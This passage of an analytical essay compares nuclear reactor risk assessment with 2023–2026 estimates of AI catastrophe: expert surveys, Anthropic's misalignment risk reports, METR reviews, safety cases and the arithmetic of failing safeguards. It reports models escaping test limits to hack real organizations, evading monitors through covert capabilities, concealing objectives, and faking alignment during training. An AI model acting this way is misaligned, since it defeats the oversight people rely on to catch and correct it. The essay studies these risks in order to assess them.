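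Even odds of such an event in 50 years, with 415 reactors now operating, means about one event in 30,000 reactor-years. The Study's costliest accident did $14 billion of damage in 1975 prices, perhaps $60 billion in 2013 prices, and had a probability of around one in a billion per reactor-year. The comparison is rough, because the Study left out the cost of the wrecked reactor and of replacing its electricity, and considered one reactor at a time. But the frequencies differ by a factor of more than 10,000, and no plausible adjustment for costs would eliminate that difference.

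The forecast also has a weakness, because it depends heavily on one or two events. In *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, Wheatley and colleagues also estimated 1 to 1.4 events a year across the world's reactors in 2014. This figure rests on much firmer data, but its definition of an event includes any accident that killed one person or did $50,000 of damage.

### When an accident counts against a calculation

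In *Disowning Fukushima* (2014), the sociologist John Downer asked why the Fukushima accident had done so little harm to the credibility of reactor risk assessment. He identified four arguments that defenders used: that the assessment had not really failed, that a failure at one plant was irrelevant to others, that people had broken the rules on which the assessment relied, and that the assessment had been faulty but analysts had since corrected it. Any of these can be true of a particular accident, but Downer objected that together they can explain away almost any accident, so that experience never counts against the method.

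The treatment of the precursor study fits his argument well. INPO and, more cautiously, Minogue obtained low estimates by assuming that the industry had corrected the causes of the worst events. If analysts made this assumption after every accident, they would always get a low rate, whatever the true one, because they would drop each melt from the count as soon as it happened. The objection to leaving out Chernobyl is weaker, because American regulators would not have licensed its design. A reasonable test is whether the analyst would have excluded the reactor before the accident, which would allow excluding Chernobyl but not Fukushima's reactors.

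The defenders' best reply is that plants differ and have improved. A world average combines reactors with very different calculated risks. In NUREG-1150's second draft, the estimate for Zion was more than 100 times the one for Peach Bottom, even allowing for the difference between a mean and a median. Some evidence of improvement does not depend on excluding anything. Minogue's staff put the core-damage frequency for 1980 and 1981 at about one in 4,000, roughly a tenth of the estimate for the 1970s. *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's report on those two years, also found that the average had fallen, although it could not show that every decrease was statistically significant.

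Later risk assessments also fit the record better than the Study did. Their published average of 3 melts per 10,000 reactor-years, six times the Study's figure, would predict about 1.5 melts over the whole American record, and one occurred. The match is partly luck, since Minogue considered most of those assessments already out of date. But it suggests that analysts who examined more plants, after Three Mile Island, made more accurate estimates.

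The newest calculated melt rates for today's reactors are much harder to confirm. American plants have run for about 4,700 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another melt, which gives a 95 percent upper limit of roughly one melt per 1,550 reactor-years. The 1989 estimates for Surry and Peach Bottom average about one per 63,000, a rate some 40 times lower that only calculation supports.

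Precursors happen often enough to count, so they offer a better check than core melts. By 1999 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had published sixteen reports on precursors, covering 1969 to 1997, and used them as a partial check on the accidents that risk assessments predicted (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1999). It also set itself a goal of no more than one significant precursor a year. Failure to meet that goal can show up within a year or two, whereas a wrong estimate of the melt rate could go unnoticed for decades.

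## Probability estimates of AI catastrophe and how they are used, 2023–2026

Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes comparable to the records of failed pumps, stuck valves and, eventually, melted cores that reactor analysts had. The term "AI catastrophe" usually means that AI systems, or people using them, kill a very large number of people or permanently take control away from humanity. Researchers and forecasters have given percentages for the probability of this over the whole future of the technology, which others have mostly quoted as a warning. The companies that build the most capable systems have judged the risk from their own models, usually in words such as "low", to justify continuing to train and sell them. A smaller group has begun to build estimates from the probabilities of separate events, as Rasmussen's team did.

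### Surveys of researchers and forecasters

The most quoted percentages come from AI Impacts, a project that surveys published machine learning researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the results of the project's 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. The survey asked most of them one of three questions about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

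| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI systems causing this outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing this outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI systems is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the researchers asked about loss of control gave a median of 10 percent, double the 5 percent from those asked the broader question. The gap between the two means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. AI Impacts found the same medians in 2022 with much smaller groups. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

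The means are also two to three times the medians, because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. The middle half of the answers to the general question spanned 19 percentage points. A speaker can accurately quote either the mean of 16 percent to alarm an audience or the median of 5 percent to calm it. NUREG-1150 averaged its experts' estimates with equal weights, so its method would give the mean. In this survey, that method lets a few respondents who are almost certain of disaster raise the figure considerably.

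*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 percent, while Yann LeCun, one of the best-known researchers in the field, considers it effectively zero. The paper's survey found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Part of the disagreement may therefore arise because experts have not considered the same arguments, and surveying more of them would not fix that.

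Estimates depend at least as much on who answers as on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that used a version of the general question with the audience of a Harvard event. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5 percent, about three times the researchers' 16.2 percent. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, the question included an added remark about AI progress being unimpeded, and people chose from ranges instead of writing a number. More than two years of rapid AI progress had also passed between the two surveys. The figures don't show how much each of these differences contributed.

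The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, tried to reduce such disagreements in a 2022 tournament. It had specialists exchange arguments with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Months of discussion did little to close the gap. The superforecasters' record is a reason to take their estimates seriously, but they earned it on questions that were resolved within a year or two.

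None of these figures describes a particular AI system. They summarize opinions and nobody calculated them, so they are more like the poll of experts behind WASH-740 than like WASH-1400. People have mainly used them to argue that the problem deserves attention, and the difference between 3 and 16 percent hardly matters for that purpose. Many leading AI scientists made the same argument without a number in May 2023, when they signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

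### How Anthropic moved from "very low" to "low"

The companies' verdicts concern specific models and support specific decisions. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed ones. Those discussed here concern misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

The practice began with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues examined the models the company had deployed by the summer of 2025. They concluded that the risk that a model, acting on its own, would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with an internal review and a review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

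Anthropic still judged the risk to be "very low" in the summer of 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report of test results released with the model on July 24, based this verdict on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had already judged Fable 5 to pose very low risk, and Opus 5 was not more capable overall and showed no new alignment problems that concerned the company. The full wording, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 5*, was "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview".

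Three weeks later Anthropic raised its estimate to "low" in its August *Risk Report* (2026), which covered its models as of July 15. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) that the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. In one set, a contractor's configuration error had left models connected to the internet during tests of their hacking ability, although their instructions said they had no access. Four models broke into the systems of real organizations. OpenAI had also found in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, kept the estimate at "low" and cited the August report for the reasoning.

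Anthropic changed another verdict in August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, the company had discovered a gap in one of its safeguards against misuse for chemical and biological weapons that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. It revised its estimate of that risk for the earlier period as well, because the earlier verdict had wrongly assumed that the safeguard worked.

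### The argument behind the verdict

The case on misalignment in the 186-page August report resembles a fault tree with words in place of numbers. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the structure. Anthropic lists eight pathways to a catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research, planting hidden weaknesses in code, copying itself to outside computers, or distorting government decisions. It then adds up the risk from these pathways, from any unlisted pathway, and from somebody deliberately making a model misaligned.

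For the listed pathways, Anthropic considers three kinds of misalignment. The risk from each is roughly:

chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would do × chance that safeguards fail to stop it.

The post gives Anthropic's level for each factor:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if unchecked | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High, since Anthropic has seen it | Low | Low |
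| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very low | Not stated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and present only in certain situations | Low for these two factors together | | Low |

The middle row covers the worst case, a model that is secretly and thoroughly misaligned. Anthropic is not confident that it could contain such a model, so it relies on arguments that none exists. It argues that earlier models trained in similar ways showed no such misalignment, that the models it deliberately trained to misbehave were easy to catch, and that its alignment tests would have found some evidence. Anthropic was less confident in the second argument after the attack on Hugging Face.

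Much of this depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to monitor them. If that claim is right, finding no sign of severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none. If it is wrong, that finding is much weaker evidence, and several of the other claims weaken with it. Anthropic lists this first among the limitations of its assessment. It also acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities may change suddenly as they grow.

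Anthropic's case for the safeguards is a chain of events that would suit an event tree. A misaligned model would probably try to do harm more than once, many of the attempts would happen where the company monitors, it would probably notice at least one, and it would then probably act in time. Suppose, with invented figures, that the monitors catch each attempt with a probability of 0.2 and that the model makes ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of catching at least one is:

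1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

The argument is strong when a model has to try many times, but weak when a single attempt is enough to cause harm. Anthropic therefore treats irreversible harm separately. It argues that such harm would most likely begin with a model escaping or running unnoticed inside the company, and that the safeguards would probably stop either one.

The LessWrong post describes the argument about unlisted pathways as unsatisfying because it amounts to Anthropic having tried hard to think of others. Rasmussen's team made much the same argument in 1975, saying it was highly confident that it had missed nothing important. But Anthropic's decomposition is still useful in practice because a critic can dispute one factor without rejecting the rest.

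### Who checked the verdicts

METR has reviewed most of Anthropic's published assessments, with very different levels of access. For the February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, it had some non-public material and examined the claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from models automating research and development. METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR was judging the argument, not the risk itself, and the Lewis Committee drew the same distinction between WASH-1400's error bands and its estimate.

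The change from "very low" to "low" for misalignment risk received a lighter review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report and described itself as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any part of the review but made no cuts, and METR wrote that it changed none of its conclusions during that process. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarized the result as METR questioning the method but affirming that the risk was low. Anthropic also published a review of the assessment by Claude, which is not an independent opinion on Claude's safety.

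METR had much better access for its work on automated research. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, the reviewers saw a private version of the report and extensive internal data. They agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that the evidence could help competitors. METR published its main conclusions and a table describing what it could not discuss.

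In 1975, outside readers had the full Study but could not follow its calculation. METR's assessment has a conclusion that readers can follow, though they have to trust METR about most of the evidence. Relying on METR is still better than having only the developer's word, and the disclosure of what was missing helps.

### A threshold with a number in it

The dispute about automated research involves a numerical limit. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, has a threshold for models that speed up its progress in AI. One test is whether they double the pace. This number measures speed, not the probability of a catastrophe, but an outsider can use it to say that the company has passed the limit, which is not possible with a word like "low".

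In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and said it believed that using the model internally did not double its rate of progress. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* cites a point estimate of 1.88 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When analysts refitted the underlying model 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or more. With roughly one chance in three of being above the limit, a company can reasonably wait if it has to act only when it is shown to be above the limit, but not if it has to show that it is below. The wording of Anthropic's threshold decides which case applies, since it covers acceleration that the company "observes or expects". A day after the release, Anthropic said in a filing to investors that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

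Mowshowitz tentatively agreed that misalignment risk was still low. He objected that Anthropic reached its other verdicts by collecting a great deal of data and then making a judgment, without stating which results would have changed its mind. He also worried that Anthropic's updates to its case with each new model could each be reasonable while the whole argument slowly loses its support. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic noted that the model had stronger covert capabilities, which weakened some supporting claims, but judged that the conclusions still held.

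### The same company's warnings

Anthropic also had to describe its risks to prospective investors. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, the company warned in its registration statement of October 26, 2026, that misaligned AI behavior inside the company could undermine safety research and introduce weaknesses into future models. It wrote that its monitoring did not cover every deployment and might miss subtle misbehavior, and that more capable models had become better at getting around oversight, including by concealing their objectives.

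These statements do not contradict the August verdict. A risk can be low and still deserve a warning, and the report lists several of the same doubts among its limitations. Investors can sue a company that leaves a danger out of a share prospectus, so the company lists everything that might go wrong. A company explaining why it may go on using a model has to reach a conclusion, and people repeat that conclusion rather than the doubts. Neither document gives a probability, so a reader cannot compare the reassurance with the warning.

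### Safety cases

Several researchers and companies want AI developers to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Regulators in other hazardous industries have long relied on them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers use them to explain why their systems are safe enough to build or release. The paper takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, and leaves others to decide how much risk is acceptable.

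A safety case need not contain a probability, but some advocates of safety cases would like one. In sketches of possible safety cases on its alignment blog, Anthropic wrote that it was probably impossible to prove mathematically that an AI system was safe in the real world, but that a safety case should still support a clear conclusion, "ideally a bound on the probability of catastrophe". Anthropic's August 2026 assessment has much of the structure of a safety case, but it states its conclusion as a word instead of a bound on probability.

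Specialists in safety engineering have criticized safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable systems at any given time. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) proposes rethinking the foundations of these safety cases. It comes from the University of York, where researchers work on assuring the safety of other technologies.

OpenAI took up the idea after the attack on Hugging Face. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, the company wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and conceded that such cases would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behavior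 emerges at each level of capability.

The guidelines are mostly precautions. As The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarizes them, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, track whether models recognize that they are being tested, and keep tamper-proof records of what models do. Developers should also attack their own sandboxes, the isolated environments in which models train, to find gaps. A monitoring system should be able to pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not later use by employees or customers.

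OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases by November 18. It described several layers of protection, so that if one failed the others could still prevent harm, and said that OpenAI now trained its most capable models without live internet access. The company had also paused some training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. A model needs one safety review to move from research to internal use and another before public release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Both bodies are part of the OpenAI organization.

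Rasmussen's team estimated the probability that each of a reactor's layers of protection would fail. OpenAI's two posts give no such estimates, which is consistent with the Lewis Committee's advice for cases where data are too sparse to support them.

### Models built from parts

Some researchers do want probability estimates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) follows the method of WASH-1400 most directly. Assessors examine different aspects of an AI system and sample its possible hazards rather than trying to list them all. They trace each hazard forward to the harm it could cause and backward to its possible causes, much as in event trees and fault trees. They estimate the risk along each path and record their reasons and uncertainty in a workbook, so another assessor can see how they reached each number, which was often impossible with WASH-1400.

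SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has modeled the narrower risk of criminals and other attackers using AI to break into computers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes six steps. The analysts choose representative attack scenarios and model each one. They use threat reports, past cases and expert review to estimate the risk when attackers use little or no AI. Then they pick measurable signs of what an AI system can do, such as its score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. They estimate how a given score would change each part of the model, and finally combine the estimates and their uncertainties.

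The arithmetic resembles the Study's. The following example uses invented figures for one kind of attack.

| Factor | Little or no AI | AI system with a given test score |
|---|---|---|
| Groups making this attack | 50 | 75 |
| Attempts per group per year | 4 | 6 |
| Chance of getting into the target's computers | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Chance of then causing damage | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Damage per successful attack | $2 million | $2 million |

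Without AI, there are 50 × 4 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 10 successful attacks a year, costing $20 million. With AI, there are 75 × 6 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 40, costing about $81 million. No factor rises by more than half, but together the increases multiply the damage by about four.

The uncertainty grows in the same way. If each of the four increases has an error factor of 2 and the errors are independent, the result has an error factor of exp(√4 × ln 2) = 4. The true multiplier could be from 1, meaning AI makes no difference, to 16. If the same experts were too optimistic or too pessimistic about every step, the range would be 0.25 to 65.

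The baseline in SaferAI's models is firmer than the estimated increase due to AI, because cyberattacks are common enough to leave records, while the increase rests on judgment. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the increase in a Delphi study, in which experts give separate estimates, see one another's, and revise their own. Language models also produced estimates, which one expert checked for implausible values. That check would catch an absurd figure like the one-in-a-trillion estimate for the control rods, but it would probably miss a set of figures that were all too low by half.

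The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), draws on the literature on probabilistic risk analysis and expert elicitation for reactors and other infrastructure. SaferAI's choice of subject is sensible because attacks happen often enough for researchers to correct the model from experience within a few years. However, the model estimates yearly damage from familiar crimes, which provides little information about the events in the AI Impacts questions.

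### Numerical limits and the law

A company can base a decision on a risk estimate only if it has a limit to compare the estimate with. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguished a risk threshold, which limits the probability and severity of harm, from a capability threshold, which limits what a model can do. They found that companies did not seem to use risk thresholds when deciding whether to develop or release a model. Companies had instead used capabilities to define what was too dangerous.

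OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets "High" and "Critical" levels of capability. OpenAI will not deploy a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and at the Critical level the same condition applies during development. OpenAI can test a model's capabilities, but whether the remaining risk is small enough is a judgment that its leadership makes on the recommendation of the Safety Advisory Group.

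Koessler and her colleagues described two ways to use a risk threshold. A company could compare its risk estimate directly with the threshold and stop if the estimate was higher, or it could use the threshold beforehand to work out which capabilities need which safeguards. In an invented example of the second method, society accepts a one in 10,000 chance per year of a certain kind of attack, and a model able to guide a beginner through it would raise the chance to one in 1,000. Before releasing any model with that ability, the company would need safeguards that stop at least nine in ten attempts. It would not have to recalculate the risk each time.

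"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" (2024) recommended that companies set risk thresholds to give their decisions a principled basis and use them to help set capability thresholds. For now, companies should rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are not reliable enough. The paper argued that regulators were ultimately the right people to set the limits, and that risk thresholds should count for more if the estimates improved. This is close to the division between risk-informed and risk-based regulation that the NRC adopted in the 1990s.

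The NRC's goal for people living near a nuclear plant allows about two cancer deaths per million people per year. A 5 percent chance of human extinction over 100 years is an average risk of about 500 deaths per million people per year, or 250 times as much. The comparison is loose, because the surveyed researchers were also asked about permanent disempowerment, which need not kill anyone, and because they were judging a whole technology rather than one installation. But if a regulator accepted the median researcher's estimate and applied a limit like the NRC's, the AI industry would far exceed it. If the regulator instead accepted the developers' verdicts of "low" risk, it would need to know what probability "low" stands for before it could apply the limit.

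Legislators have not set a numerical limit on the probability of an AI catastrophe. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk, including the thresholds they use. It defines a catastrophe by its size, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from one incident, and covers any "foreseeable and material" risk of one. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic" risks of their most capable general-purpose models. A code of practice published in July 2025 to help them comply asks for estimates of the probability and severity of harm, in words or numbers. Its signatories must define levels of risk by what a model can do, and may add risk estimates.

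OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses both laws in a single document, using "systemic" risk to mean both the European category and California's catastrophic risk. The framework applies to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models it uses only internally, where the danger is that a model might get around human oversight. A developer can comply with both laws without stating the probability of a catastrophe.

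## The Lewis Committee's questions put to AI risk estimates

The Lewis Committee's criticisms of WASH-1400 amount to six questions. Do the analysts have data on failures? Do the safeguards fail independently? Does the analysis cover the accidents that matter? Does the final range include all the known uncertainty? Can an outsider retrace the calculation? Does the summary match the analysis? The same questions apply to an AI developer's verdict of "low" risk, because the developer uses it to justify going ahead.

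Others have already connected the two fields. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts and names WASH-1400 as a particular inspiration. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies risk assessment as engineers practice it in oil refining and chemicals. The blog post *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study* is more skeptical. It finds little evidence in the Study on whether people can know in advance what to do about AI, because the subject was highly specialized, many people were already worried about it, and the team made a huge number of small predictions instead of a few important ones.

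That is a fair objection to using the Study as a lesson in long-range forecasting, but it matters less for judging how analysts build and present an estimate, especially now that some AI risk models also consist of many small estimates. The committee wrote only about reactors, so applying its questions to AI is an inference.

### Failure data

Rasmussen's team had no data on core melts, but it had records for pumps, valves and switches. AI analysts have test results, incident records and expert judgment, and Jackson and colleagues find problems with all three. A test score can show that a model has a capability, but not how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow. Incident reports are patchy, and databases of software vulnerabilities usually do not record whether AI helped an attacker. As attackers adopt AI, researchers will find it harder to know how often attacks would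 succeed without it, which they need to know to estimate how much AI increases that rate. Experts need tests and incidents to calibrate their judgment, so their judgment cannot fully make up for poor data.

Developers can count how often some AI safeguards fail. Their staff can attack a filter 10,000 times and record how often harmful output gets through, much as plant operators test a pump. Nobody has a comparable count of models with severe hidden aims, but the case for low misalignment risk depends heavily on there being no such models.

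Counting past harm does not solve this problem. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that a trend in deaths caused by AI would probably imply a very low chance of extinction, but would describe current systems, not the future ones that people worry about. Lewis and colleagues similarly questioned whether about 2,000 reactor-years of naval experience applied to commercial plants.

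Some analysts use language models in place of scarce experts, which creates a problem that reactor analysts never faced. Jackson and colleagues see promise in this approach but warn that it is circular, because the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risk is being estimated.

### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer relies on three safeguards against misuse: training that makes the model refuse, a filter on its output and a monitor that looks for suspicious accounts. Each fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is:

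0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a cause that defeats all three, such as a way of disguising a request that none of them recognizes. The chance becomes:

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)³ ≈ 0.001, or one in 1,000.

The shared cause makes the risk a thousand times higher. With 1,000 attempts a year, the developer should expect one success in a thousand years without a shared cause and one every year with it. The second estimate may be too low, because an attacker who finds a shared flaw will use it again until the developer notices.

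Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the two extremes for the chance that ten safeguards all fail when each fails one time in ten. The chance is one in 10 billion if the failures are independent and one in ten if the safeguards always fail together. When a tenth of the failures share a cause, it is about one in 100. It is almost the same with only three safeguards, so the other seven add very little unless they fail for different reasons.

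Dung and Mai then compared seven methods for making AI systems behave as intended against seven conditions that could defeat them. The three cheapest methods are training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, including a model that learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' aims. Six of the seven methods are vulnerable to a model drawing dangerous lessons from good training. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and it leaves out monitoring and testing. Their table contains only yes-or-no judgments, so readers cannot use it to calculate the fraction of failures that share a cause.

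They recommend that researchers often choose a less reliable method if it fails for different reasons, and the arithmetic supports this. Two safeguards like those in the first example, with a tenth of their failures shared, both fail about 11 times in 10,000. Adding a third that fails 1 percent of the time but shares the same causes lowers this only to 10 in 10,000, while adding one that fails 10 percent of the time for unrelated reasons lowers it to about 1 in 10,000.

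A developer can partly measure the overlap. If 100 of 10,000 test attacks get past the filter, testers can run those 100 against the monitor. If 12 also get past the monitor, the joint failure rate is 12 in 10,000, whereas assuming independence would give about 1 in 10,000. This test finds only the shared causes that the testers' attacks trigger, but it is much better than multiplying the separate failure rates.

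Analysts who model attacks have a similar problem, because success at one step makes success at the next more likely. Jackson and colleagues write that most current risk models assume independence and that this is "rarely justified", since an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. An attack with four steps, each with a 30 percent chance of success, succeeds less than 1 percent of the time if the steps are independent. If all four depend on the same skill, it could succeed up to 30 percent of the time. Estimating every dependence takes a lot of work, because a risk model with five parameters has ten pairs to consider and one with ten has 45.

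### Paths that nobody has listed

The committee judged completeness by whether the missing accidents could at least double the risk. Rasmussen's team could search for them more easily because every serious accident had to involve a core melt, whereas the AI risk pathways that Anthropic lists have no such event in common.

Jackson and colleagues reported that many current AI risk models may in effect give only lower bounds of risk, because they cover a small selection of scenarios. Nobody has an objective standard for when a selection is sufficient. Cybersecurity analysts share a catalog of attack steps, MITRE ATT&CK, but no equivalent exists for biological weapons, large-scale manipulation or loss of control.

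A lower bound can show that a risk is too high, since adding the missing paths can only raise it, but showing that a risk is low enough requires an upper bound. A list of scenarios cannot provide one without a separate argument about everything left out. That argument becomes harder as the claimed risk gets smaller. Doubling the Study's figure required a missed accident with a frequency of one in 20,000 reactor-years, but a missed path with a probability of one in a million would double a claim of one in a million.

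### Combining estimates that differ by orders of magnitude

In his contest essay on AI forecasting, *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates tried to carry wide uncertainty through a calculation of the risk from out-of-control AI. His best estimate was about 1.6 percent, and he thought the true risk was more likely than not below 3 percent. He argued that "means are misleading" when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude.

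In a thread titled *Dissolving AI Risk*, commenters on the essay disagreed about whether to combine forecasts with an ordinary average or a geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. If one expert puts the risk at 0.1 percent and another at 40 percent, the ordinary average is about 20 percent and the geometric mean is 2 percent. WASH-1400 used the geometric mean to combine its two models of control-rod failure.

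One commenter saw fairly sound reasons to use the geometric mean of the odds by default, and also a reasonable case for the ordinary average. If the two experts' views are equally credible models of the world, the formula that the Lewis Committee accepted gives the ordinary average. Readers need Bates's full distribution as well as the average, because it shows that much of the average comes from a minority of cases in which the danger is severe.

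### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

A well-calculated range still covers only the uncertainties that the analysts thought of. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, addressed the rest by noting that a report's probability assumes that the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

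The report supplies only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose that an AI developer claims a one in a million chance of catastrophe. A reader thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and that the risk would be one in 100 if it did. Then:

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

Nearly all of this comes from the second term. The table applies the same two assumptions to other claims.

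| Probability according to the argument | Probability after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 900 |
| 1 in 20,000 (the Study's core-melt rate) | About 1 in 6,700 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 |

Once the claimed probability is below about one in 10,000, lowering it further hardly changes the total. To reduce the total further, the developer has to make the argument more reliable or show that the risk would be small even if the argument failed.

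A 1 percent chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the best ones. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors. Even the Lewis Committee's report, which several experts had a year to write, contains an arithmetic error.

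The total depends heavily on the risk if the argument fails, which is much harder to estimate. If the reader put that risk at one in 10,000 instead of one in 100, the total in the example would be only 2 in a million. Ord and colleagues' main case shows that a flawed argument does not necessarily mean danger. Physicists had calculated that a particle collider at Brookhaven had less than a 2 in a billion chance per year of producing matter that would destroy the Earth. The collider had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument, which used the Earth's survival as evidence although nobody could have observed its destruction. Their corrected limit was even lower, at one in a trillion.

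*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies similar reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider. A physicist had spoken of a disaster probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, but the paper argues that the upper limit on the risk depends mostly on the chance that the safety assessment is flawed.

A second, independent argument for safety helps considerably. If each argument has a 1 percent chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. If a tenth of the failures share a cause, such as the same wrong belief about what tests reveal, that chance rises to about 1 in 1,000. Developers who offer several arguments should therefore explain what the arguments have in common.

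The formula also weakens confident predictions of disaster. Suppose someone argues that catastrophe is 99 percent likely, and a reader sees an even chance that the argument is flawed and a 5 percent risk if it is. The result is:

0.99 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.52.

The Lewis Committee had likewise found that WASH-1400 understated the uncertainty, but not that it understated the risk. Lewis told The MacNeil/Lehrer Report that he thought Rasmussen agreed. The effect on decisions is less symmetrical. A 52 percent chance of catastrophe still calls for drastic action, but raising an estimate from one in a million to one in 10,000 may make an acceptable risk unacceptable.

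### What outsiders can check, and what they hear

AI developers' assessments are easier to follow than WASH-1400, but companies withhold much of the evidence. Some secrecy is justified because a detailed model of a biological attack could help an attacker. Jackson and colleagues recommend independent evaluation and tiered disclosure, which would let a regulator or an outside reviewer see details that the public could not.

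Breaking an estimate into parts makes it easier to retrace, but may not make it more accurate. In the comments on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post about modeling attacks step by step, one reader guessed that cybersecurity experts would give better estimates if asked directly about the final outcome. That may be right, particularly if errors build up over a long chain of steps. But the only way to check a direct answer is to ask other experts. Analysts could collect both kinds of estimate and investigate any large difference.

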